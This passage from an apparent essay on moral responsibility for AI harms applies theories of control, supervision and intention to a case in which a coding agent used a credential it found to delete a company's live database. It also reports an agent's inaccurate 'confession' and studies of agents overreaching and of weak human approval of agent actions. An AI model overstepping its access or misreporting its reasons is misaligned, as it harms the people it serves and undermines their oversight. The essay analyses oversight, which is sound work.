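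- *Control through design* means settling in advance what a system can do or is likely to do. Anthropic, Cursor and Railway each had some of this control, and so did Crane, who decided where to keep the token.

Matthias and Sparrow look for the first two kinds. But a person's presence doesn't reliably show who is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone can be "in the loop" and do nothing except press a button whenever a light comes on. They also think that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand. Giving up direct operation can even increase control over the result. A driver who switches on cruise control no longer works the accelerator but gets a steadier speed. *Responsibility beyond Control*, by van de Poel and Sand, reports the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people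 use autonomous technologies to gain more control.

### Guidance control and regulative control

In a 1998 book about ordinary human action, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza influentially argued that responsibility requires only *guidance control*, which does not include the power to do otherwise. They distinguish it from *regulative control*, which does.

A car with dual controls shows the difference. A learner turns right because she wants to go right. Her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried anything else, but he never touches his wheel. She could not have made the car go left, so she lacks regulative control over its direction. But she still guides it to the right, and if she hits a cyclist there, she can't excuse herself by saying the instructor would have forced the car that way anyway. Ana, the approver, is in a similar position. Her refusal would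 not have stopped the fraudulent payment, but she still approved it through her own careless judgement, which may be why her responsibility did not seem to shrink with her score.

Guidance control has two conditions, both about the "mechanism", the process that leads to the action. One is that the mechanism must be *moderately responsive to reasons*. This means that, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it must enable the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act on them. Recognising a reason is not enough, since an agoraphobic man may agree that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but still be unable to leave the house.

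The mechanism must also be *the agent's own*, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They do this by recognizing, based on evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random, so they can't blame the coin for it.

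Crane is a little like the person with the coin. Nothing suggests that he lacked guidance control over his decision to run the agent. It is harder to say whether he guided the deletion, because the process that led to it ran partly through a system other than him. One approach is to ask what a person controls by deciding to deploy the system, and another is to ask when a system counts as part of a person's own way of acting.

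### Himmelreich's argument

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) takes the first approach and tries to refute the gap argument while granting its supporters as much as possible. He accepts that responsibility requires control and uses a demanding notion of it, modelled on regulative control. In his main case, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes a column of surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

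A person has *robust tracking control* over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

An "order" is any instruction that the system can interpret. Making an outcome more probable doesn't amount to controlling it.

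Suppose first that the commander orders the drone to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. If the drone is reliable, it would bomb the compound whenever she gave that order and never otherwise. So commanders sometimes have control over what autonomous weapons do.

The patrol is different, because the commander does not name a target. Given the same order in similar situations, the drone would have bombed somebody else or nobody. The bombing of these soldiers therefore fails clause 1, and the commander does not control this *particular outcome*. But she controls a broader one, which Himmelreich calls a *probabilistic outcome*, in which the drone is on patrol and bombs some target or none. This outcome occurs if she gives the order and not otherwise.

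Two analogies are supposed to show that this is enough. In one, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random, and the first captive dies. The killer did not control which captive died, but he controlled that one of them would, and he is plainly responsible. In the other, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to an injured climber who will otherwise die. The climber and one ranger are killed. This is the opposite of what the commander ordered, yet people can rightly ask the commander to justify taking the risk, whether or not the commander deserves blame.

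Himmelreich concludes that the gap argument is unsound, because the commander had control over something that matters, namely the risk. He sees three claims here that cannot all be true:

- The commander did not control the bombing of these soldiers.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of these soldiers.

He rejects the last one, and holds that the commander is answerable for taking the risk. A follower of Fischer and Ravizza could reject the first, since the commander may have guidance control over the bombing. Believers in moral luck reject the second, because they think people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Rejecting any of these blocks the argument. Himmelreich adds that the commander probably meets the knowledge condition too, since anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes pick the wrong target. He claims only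 to have found part of what makes her responsible, and says that blame depends on further facts, such as whether she was reckless.

### If the only way to prevent the harm is not to deploy

Controlling the probabilistic outcome only means controlling whether the drone flies, because every patrol ends with the drone having bombed some target or none. Once the drone is out of contact, the commander can no longer prevent the harm.

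This weakens the analogy with the killer. Somebody dies whatever his machine does, so he controls whether there is a death, while the commander controls only whether there is a danger of one. It seems right that she should answer for that danger. But a supporter of the responsibility gap can accept this and still insist that nobody is responsible for the deaths, and Sparrow thought we owed the relatives someone who is. Himmelreich replies that we have a clear intuition that the commander has something to answer for, but a much less clear one about what it is. This is plausible for answerability but less convincing for blame, because a commander whose drone hits nobody took exactly the same risk.

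Himmelreich may have conceded too much. The bombing of these soldiers fails clause 1 but satisfies clause 2, since it would not have happened without the order. He presents his definition only as a sufficient condition, so failing clause 1 doesn't prove that control was absent. We don't usually insist on clause 1 either. In most similar situations, a candle left burning next to a curtain doesn't start a fire, but when one does, we hold the person who left it there responsible for the fire itself. However, clause 2 alone is little more than a robust version of the but-for test, and would also pick out the mechanic without whom the drone could not have taken off. The commander's knowledge of the risk is a better candidate for what separates her from the mechanic than her power to prevent the harm.

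Control is harder to judge when keeping the drone on the ground is also dangerous. Himmelreich restricts his claim to choices in which deploying the weapon carries a risk of harm and not deploying it doesn't. Such choices are rare in war. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who refuses to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", the phrase for a wrong that someone does to avoid a worse one. Suppose the only alternative to the drone is artillery that is more likely to hit civilians. The commander then controls whether the danger to civilians comes from the drone, but not whether they are in danger at all, so whether she has control depends on how we describe the outcome.

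The commander in the mountain rescue also chooses between two risks, because the climber will die if nobody goes. We are still just as willing to ask the commander for an explanation, so a choice between two risks seems to be enough for answerability. But facing such a choice can change whether a person deserves blame, since she may have chosen the smaller risk.

The definition also assumes that commanders' areas of authority don't overlap. If a second commander would have launched the same drone, the patrol would have happened without the first commander's order, so clause 2 fails and the first commander no longer has robust tracking control. The but-for test has the same problem with redundancy. Guidance control avoids it because it doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

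At PocketOS, Crane controlled whether an agent that could run commands worked among files that included the token. He did not control whether it deleted the volume, because the same task might well have gone differently on another day. Keeping the agent switched off would have removed this source of danger, though not all danger, since a tired employee might also delete a database.

### Tracking and tracing

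Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and apply Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to that larger process. It can include operators, interfaces, traffic rules and training as well as software. They propose two necessary conditions for a system to be under *meaningful human control*.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons bear on. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a system tracks our reasons if it would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts differed in a way that matters.

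*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

An image classifier illustrates a failure of tracking. It distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Suppose a sheep farmer connects this classifier to a trap. She knows about the snow and knows that her neighbours will blame her if a dog dies, but she leaves the trap on during a cold week. Tracing holds because she understands the classifier's flaw and that she will be blamed, but tracking fails because the trap would close on any husky in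 the snow, which she has good reason to avoid.

Repairing the classifier could reverse this. It now responds to the animal itself and distinguishes wolves from dogs well enough to count as tracking. But the farmer has sold the farm to someone who accepts responsibility for the trap and believes it never makes mistakes. The engineers know that it sometimes does, but assume that checking is the owner's job. No single person meets both parts of the test, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, with well-informed programmers who don't feel responsible and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. They think this is arguably a responsibility gap. Their theory, unlike Himmelreich's argument, allows for gaps and is meant to help designers prevent them.

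A system can be under meaningful human control and still be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is culpable. The tracked reasons can also be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the user, while a different person passes the tracing test. Who is responsible therefore depends mostly on tracing.

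The deletion at PocketOS looks like a failure of tracking. Everyone involved had overwhelming reason to keep the live data, but the agent would presumably have sent the same request whether the volume held live bookings or test data. Railway's interface was equally unresponsive to that reason, since it deleted whatever the request named. Because the theory covers the whole arrangement, Railway's new 48-hour delay improves tracking by giving a person time to notice the mistake, even though the agent is unchanged.

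It is less clear whether the tracing condition is met. Crane surely knew that his customers would hold him to account, but he says he did not know what the token could do. Railway knew what the token could do but not where Crane kept it. The definition says "in a position to understand", so Crane may still meet it if he could have found out. Whether he could have is another form of the dispute over what he should have known.

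### When reasons do not settle what to do

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons give a system some direction. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that they often don't favour any one option. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist may find that neither career is better. The careers are not exactly equal either, because if they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it usually doesn't. Kozlovski's own example is an officer who must decide what to do with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter, several responses are defensible, and more data or computing power would not reveal a best one.

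Researchers have proposed several ways to decide which reasons a system should track, but Kozlovski argues that none solves this problem. Herman Veluwenkamp would have systems track only good reasons, rather than whatever motivates the user, but the reasons for law and for music are both good. A second proposal limits the system to a fixed moral domain. A self-driving car, for instance, would not evaluate its passenger's choice of destination, even if he is going to gamble away his child's college fund. But good reasons can still conflict within that domain.

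Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio instead rank reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. In their example, a car lets its passenger take the wheel because she wants to drive, then takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish is the closer reason, but a close reason may not override a more distant one such as safety. Engineers would need to put all reasons on one scale to settle every such conflict, and Kozlovski doubts that this scale exists.

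Tracing faces a similar problem. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, and the doctor agrees. She can cite A's age, but other factors favoured patient B, and the reasons overall did not decide between them. If she doesn't know how the system handled that trade-off, she cannot explain why A got the organ instead of B.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but mentions some candidates. Designers could make a vague standard more exact, even if their choice is partly arbitrary. People could commit themselves to one option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks gives them a new reason to choose it. Or the system could make no recommendation in these cases, but if they are common, it would be much less useful.

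Tracking also has a simpler defense. A system can respond to reasons by avoiding every option they rule out, even if it picks arbitrarily among the rest. We don't think the lawyer lacks responsibility for her career because music would have been just as reasonable. This works for tracking but does not fully defend tracing. The lawyer makes the choice herself, whereas in the organ case some feature of the system's training may determine the choice without anybody having decided that it should.

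The agent's earlier choice about how to handle the login problem may have been one of these cases, because a user might reasonably want it either to stop and ask or to look for a safe way around the problem. Deleting a live database was not, because the reasons against it were overwhelming.

### Control gaps in place of responsibility gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They hold that when an autonomous machine does harm, either nobody deserves blame, as with an ordinary accident, or someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator deserves it indirectly. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting although there is no human to blame. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason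 to blame someone, and since nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, blame can't be fitting when there is no one to blame.

This may be a valid objection to their definition, but Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on that definition. He relies on an obligation to our enemies, which doesn't require anyone to do the impossible because we can meet it by not using the weapons.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the real problem lies in the machines. A machine has a *control gap* if its causal control falls short of the guidance control it should emulate. It can only emulate guidance control because, as a minimal agent, it cannot respond to moral reasons, but engineers can build it to behave as if it did. How closely it should do so depends on risk. A drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk even if he gets home safely, while a careful driver who crashes because the sun was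 in her eyes does not. Similarly, a machine has a control gap if it poses more risk than is acceptable for its kind, whether or not it has done harm. One criticism is that this would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher than for people.

The duty to close control gaps falls on the machine's *enablers*, the people who design, build, maintain and regulate it. They can make the machine better at responding to reasons, give its operators meaningful control, surround it with safety barriers, or restrict where it runs. If they neglect this duty, they are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly for any harm it causes, much as someone who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash.

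An agent that can delete a company's live data on a guess very plausibly has a control gap. Railway's delay is the kind of safety barrier Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe, because it makes the agent less dangerous without making it more sensitive to reasons. Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS could each have reduced the risk, but the theory doesn't provide a way to divide the duty among them.

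A control gap is also a fact about a machine, and a neglected duty is what connects a person to the harm. A control gap can exist without such neglect, though Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write as though it always involves it. For example, a machine might have a dangerous fault that no known test would have revealed. If the risk counts as acceptable, there is no control gap and nobody is to blame. If it counts as unacceptable, there is a control gap, but the enablers have an excellent excuse. Anyone who expected to find a responsible person will probably call the second case a responsibility gap under another name. More recently, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) has proposed dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which are about knowledge, and "control misalignments".

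### What greater autonomy takes away

As an AI system chooses more of its own steps, a person by definition directly controls fewer of them. The system often becomes harder to stop too, but mainly because it acts quickly. If a system made its own plans but carried them out over a week, people would have plenty of time to interrupt it.

The power to decide whether the system runs doesn't shrink in this way, but it determines less about what happens. Starting an agent that can only edit text has a fairly narrow range of possible results. The range is far wider when the same action starts an agent that can find credentials and send commands to a cloud provider. In Himmelreich's terms, the user keeps control over the probabilistic outcome but loses control over more and more particular outcomes. He leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still belong to the outcome that a commander controls,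 and that question matters more as the range widens. People can also lose the power to decide whether a system runs, if agents start other agents without anyone's approval or if a hospital depends so heavily on a system that switching it off would kill patients.

As an AI system becomes more autonomous, developers lose control over its individual steps, since they build it to find steps that nobody has written down. But they can still limit what it can access, because this doesn't require anyone to predict those steps. A token that could only manage domains would have protected the database from this agent, from a far more autonomous one and from a careless employee. These limits fail only if the system can remove them, for example by creating its own tokens.

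Tracking may even improve as agents become more capable. A more capable agent might have checked whether the volume was live before deleting it, which would have served Crane's reasons better even though the agent chose more of its own steps. Tracing is likely to get harder, because fewer people will be able to understand what such a system can do.

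## Supervision: having the duty and the power to step in

Suppose Railway's 48-hour delay had already existed on 24 April, and PocketOS had asked an employee to check for pending deletions. If she saw the live volume among them and did nothing, she would be at least partly to blame for the loss, even though she never started the agent or gave it a command. Her responsibility would come from *supervision*, which combines a duty to watch a system with the power to intervene.

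Supervision makes people responsible for failing to act only if they have both the duty and the power to step in. Suppose a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard is looking at her phone. Dozens of sunbathers also failed to save him, and failures to act can be causes. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply the NESS test to an imagined collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed one, and count several people's omissions among its causes. The same test might count the sunbathers' omissions along with the lifeguard's. We blame the lifeguard in particular because watching the water was her duty. But we wouldn't blame her if somebody had locked her in her hut, because she would have had no power to save him.

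People usually acquire the duty to supervise by accepting a job. They can also acquire it by starting something dangerous, so Crane may have had some duty to monitor the agent even if nobody at PocketOS had the title of supervisor.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often classify automated systems by how much control a person has over their actions. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) illustrates the usual three designs with weapons. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person gives it input or permission, as when someone picks the target for a satellite-guided bomb. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, for example, the American Patriot air defence system engages targets unless the operator aborts the launch. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in individual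 actions once the system is running.

The first two designs differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An in-the-loop system waits for her approval, so she contributes to any harm by an act, whereas an on-the-loop system goes ahead unless she stops it, so she contributes by an omission. This difference can be slight in practice, because someone who approves every request without reading it prevents no more harm than someone who never looks at the screen. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly argues that if approvals at a bank or other financial firm are a formality, an agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy specifies. As a remedy, it recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals, and whether they catch faulty proposals that testers have planted.

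A person can also end up out of the loop while a system is running. If an enemy jams the radio link to an on-the-loop weapon, its operator can no longer stop it, so Miller wants commanders to decide beforehand whether a weapon that loses contact should stop attacking. Crane may have been in a similar position at PocketOS. If ICAEW is right that he was monitoring the agent, he was nominally on the loop but effectively out of it for those nine seconds.

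### Noticing, judging and acting in time

To prevent a harm, a supervisor has to notice what the system is doing, judge correctly that it is dangerous, and act before it is too late. Failure at any step lets the harm through, so the chances multiply. Take some made-up figures. A supervisor notices half of an agent's dangerous commands, recognises the danger in 80% of those she notices, and manages to stop 60% of those she recognises. Her chance of stopping any one dangerous command is

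0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24.

About three in four commands get past her, although none of the three figures looks terrible. Perfect judgement would raise the share she stops to only 0.30, while noticing every command would raise it to 0.48.

If a conscientious person in her position would stop only 24% of such commands, the fact that one got through is poor evidence that she was careless. We would need to know which step failed and why. She might have been reading the news, or the command might have finished before she could read it. Whoever designed her job may be more responsible than she is, if they knew or should have known how little chance it gave her to stop such commands.

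Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight, by which they mean oversight that reduces risk:

- *Causal power*: the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what might go wrong and which intervention would help.
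- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are equivalent to moral responsibility, so an effective supervisor is one who is morally responsible and also has the right intentions. If someone overseeing a university admissions system deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, he is responsible for what he does, but his oversight is not effective because his intentions are wrong.

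Under this equation, negligent supervisors seem to escape responsibility too easily. One who never bothered to learn how the system works lacks epistemic access, and one who arrives drunk lacks self-control, so neither would be responsible for the harms they fail to prevent. The obvious fix is to consider an earlier time, when the first could have read the manual and the second could have stayed sober. The ordinary knowledge condition already allows for this, because it covers what a person should have known.

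It is harder to know what to do when a supervisor's attention fades without any bad decision on her part. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking information oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when the system works well, because it is then rational for people to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A more reliable system can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain. Training that exposes supervisors to system errors can help, which is a reason to hold an employer that provides none partly responsible.

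### Whether a supervisor needs the system's reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that a person in the loop often cannot be responsible for a decision unless she can find out why the system recommended it. They imagine a hiring system that ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants for a management job, perhaps because of her race. If Herbert, the human resources manager, sees only the ranking and rejects her, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he had no idea that her race had played a part. If nobody could have foreseen the bias, the developers would not be responsible for the discrimination either.

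Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert needs an explanation, ideally one that gives the system's reasons for its recommendation. These reasons are most useful when he and the system disagree, because the system may have information he lacks, and he may know something about April that is missing from the system's data. He can combine the two only if he can see what the system relied on.

Their argument is convincing for recommendations like this one but less so for supervision in general. An employee who sees an agent's request to delete a live database can refuse it without knowing why the agent made it. Herbert knows that he doesn't know why April came last. If he could have asked, or could have ignored a ranking that nobody would explain, then relying on it was his choice, and he may deserve some blame for the discrimination. The excuse works better if his employer made him follow the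 ranking.

Explanations must also be accurate and usable, and the PocketOS agent's "confession" shows that fluent text about a system's reasons can be neither. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to find mistakes in records of an agent's steps, and participants missed small errors with large effects. When a new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. More confidence without more accuracy arguably makes supervision worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

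### How people supervise AI agents at work

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all of them. A better test is whether people refuse the dangerous ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

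Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it would let an automated check replace human approval by default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences. But real users would have to do several times better than the testers for their approval to be much of a safeguard.

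In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found better but still poor results among 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 everyday actions, such as spending money and sending messages, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. They may have stayed more alert than Anthropic's testers because so many of the actions were out of bounds. Approving such an action isn't always a mistake, since a user may be glad of something she didn't ask for.

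Another group in Yan's study could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action. This gave them the power to prevent the harm beforehand, but they mostly postponed using it, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved most of the overreaching actions. The share they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually.

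Developers reported similar habits in a survey of 203 of them by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In it, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Reading the code carefully does not replace checking the actions, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work.

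Wu and colleagues also found that 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and review actions less closely, though the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A supervisor who knows of such problems and still approves an agent's requests without looking has a weaker excuse than one who has never heard of them.

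As people gain experience, they seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. The rate at which they interrupt the agent also rises, from about 5% to 9%. This could be a sensible way to ration attention. Anthropic's figures show that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, so people apparently can supervise when there is something substantial to judge. A company that sends its supervisors hundreds of trivial requests is therefore partly responsible if they stop reading them.

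Even an attentive supervisor may not be able to judge the work. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares people and AI agents on the same office tasks. The people, who had an AI assistant on most of the workdays, passed 69% of the technical checks, while the agents averaged 95%. On checks of discretion and fairness, the people scored 56% and the agents 57%. People can still spot mistakes in work they could not have done themselves, and 18 people caught one by their assistant. But when a supervisor disagrees with the system on a technical question, the supervisor will often be wrong.

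### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator a *moral crumple zone* when the operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. Porter and colleagues describe the same danger in cars, defence and healthcare, where the person in the loop is often the one who must prevent an accident. They accept that this person's failure to intervene may be a cause of the harm, but they call it scapegoating to infer that this person alone should answer for it.

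The approval figures show how easily a company could add an approval button, put an employee in charge of it and blame her for clicking it when something goes wrong, even if hardly anyone in her position would have refused. Some operators sense that they lack real influence. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than people who had one.

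*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 participants on whom people blame when an AI system causes harm. In the scenario, a system that sorts hospital patients by urgency ranks one patient too low, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

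The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared the three loop designs. Ratings for all four parties were nearly the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it. When the nurse was out of the loop, her or his rating changed sharply (effect size above 1.39), those of the IT staff and the board changed substantially (above 0.73), and the system's stayed the same. People therefore seem to judge a supervisor who fails to step in about as harshly as one who approves the mistake, which fits the idea that supervision makes people responsible for omissions.

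The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it failed them, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their ratings of the nurse hardly changed. The effects were modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. This partly supports Elish's worry, because people notice that those higher up are at fault but don't blame the nurse any less for it.

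Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. If the patient was plainly struggling to breathe and the nurse had time to overrule the system, she deserves some of the blame, however bad the design was. She becomes a moral crumple zone only if she is blamed for more than she could have noticed, judged and prevented.

### Command responsibility

Military law has the best-developed model of responsibility through supervision. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander can be criminally liable for war crimes she neither committed nor ordered. According to Oimann and Salatino (2025), the doctrine usually requires that she had actual control over the subordinates who committed the crimes, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. She is liable for this failure, so she can be convicted even if nothing she did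 caused the crimes.

The case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita shows why the conditions matter. A military commission sentenced him to death for atrocities that his troops committed in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. Nobody presented evidence that he had ordered the atrocities or known about them. He said that communications had broken down and that he could not control all his men. If that was true, the commission held him responsible because of his rank alone, though he had little more power to step in than an operator with a broken stop button.

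Miller applies the doctrine to an imaginary anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for military targets slightly more often than a person would. The commander must find out how reliable the weapon is and limit where and when it operates, for instance to stretches of road far from towns at hours when few civilians are driving, but she does not have to approve each shot. She cannot accept assurances she should know are unreliable. The duty applies at every level of command, so a senior officer who failed to train her properly on the weapon's limits may be the one at fault.

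This version of supervision works much better for autonomous systems than giving a person an approval button. None of these duties requires anyone to react within nine seconds, and a commander can carry them out even if the weapon chooses every target itself. They also shift attention from the nearest operator to the people who decide how a system may be used. At PocketOS, that would mean asking who decided which files and credentials a coding agent could access.

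A weapon may still do something that nobody could have foreseen, and Miller accepts that the commander is then not liable. But the commander must have the incident investigated. Miller thinks the commander can be liable for the next failure if she keeps using the weapon without trying to prevent a repeat, because that failure is now foreseeable.

That is too simple for general-purpose systems, which can fail in a different way each time. Whether the deletion at PocketOS was a first failure or a repeat of the incidents Crane listed depends on how broadly we describe the failure. The duty to investigate still helps, because an investigation can lead to safeguards, such as Railway's delay, that work against a whole class of failures.

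Another difficulty is that the doctrine was made for human subordinates, who can be guilty themselves. Oimann and Salatino distinguish responsibility for using a machine that might do harm from responsibility for the harm it actually does. They think the commander takes on responsibility for the use, but that some responsibility for the harm may be left over, since it cannot all pass to her and the machine cannot bear it. However, it isn't clear that any is left over. A machine that was never responsible has no responsibility to pass on, and when a negligent owner's dog bites someone, we don't usually worry that there is some responsibility nobody bears.

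The psychological evidence that Oimann and Salatino review raises doubts about whether the doctrine would work in practice. In a 2018 experiment, Emilie Caspar and colleagues had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who carried out orders and a victim who received painful shocks. They measured each person's *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the one who performed an action, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to underestimate this interval when they feel that they caused the result. Both the commanders and the agents who obeyed them showed less sense of agency than people who acted on their own. In a 2021 follow-up study, brain regions linked to empathy were less active in people who freely chose which orders to give than in people who freely chose and delivered the shocks themselves.

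Other findings are more favourable to the doctrine. Commanders in Caspar's research rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented Sparrow's case of the bombed soldiers to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. The Japanese participants judged a commander who sent an autonomous aircraft to be as responsible as one who sent a human pilot, while the Germans and Americans judged her more responsible. Participants in all three countries considered her less responsible than the human pilot who did the bombing.

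Oimann and Salatino rightly say that people can be responsible without feeling it, so such findings don't settle who is responsible. But the findings matter because command responsibility is also meant to make commanders supervise properly. Oimann and Salatino warn that the doctrine could have the opposite effect if commanders learn that they can deflect blame onto a machine more easily than onto a soldier, and so use machines more. The duty to investigate is probably the most vulnerable part of the doctrine, because a commander who feels little connection to a machine's mistake has little motive to find out why it happened.

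## Intention: what the person wanted the system to do

A commander who never investigates her weapon's mistakes may be partly responsible for the next civilian it kills. Sending the weapon out to kill civilians is far worse, even if the same number of people die, because she then intends their deaths. A theory based only on causation, control or supervision would leave out this difference.

Intention is harder to identify when people delegate, because they usually intend a result and leave the method to someone else. A man who asks an AI agent for a cheap flight to Lisbon intends to get to Lisbon and has no opinion about which websites the agent visits. If the agent lowers the price by falsely claiming that he is a student, he benefits from a small fraud that he did not intend.

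If he had told the agent to do whatever it took, and meant it, he would have accepted fraud in advance. If the agent had shown him its plan and he had approved it, he would have intended this particular fraud. Most users do neither. They don't mention fraud because they assume that nobody booking a flight for them will commit any, so their silence is not permission.

### Four states of mind

Criminal law grades offences partly by what was in the offender's mind. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, ranks purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, as Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent*. Moral blame follows roughly the same order:

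- *The harm was the aim.* A man tells an agent to wipe a rival firm's database, and it does.
- *The harm was a foreseen side effect.* A shop owner has an agent copy every price from a small competitor's website, knowing that so many requests will knock the site offline for a day. She wants only the prices.
- *The harm was a risk knowingly run.* A hospital manager gives an agent full access to patient records because setting limits would take all afternoon. He knows that agents sometimes delete things and hopes that this one won't.
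- *The harm was never considered.* An office worker asks an agent to clear old files from a shared drive. It doesn't occur to her that her colleagues' tax records are there too.

To distinguish an aim from a side effect, we can ask whether the person would think the plan had failed if the harm had not happened. The man with the rival would, but the shop owner would be happy if the competitor's site stayed up. The law doesn't always make this distinction. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a rule of American tort law that treats people as if they had wanted a result when they acted knowing it was substantially certain.

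Whether the office worker deserves blame depends on whether she should have thought of her colleagues' files, which is the knowledge condition again. Crane didn't want the PocketOS database deleted. He either knowingly took a risk or never considered it, depending on what he had heard about earlier incidents.

### Misuse and the innocent agent

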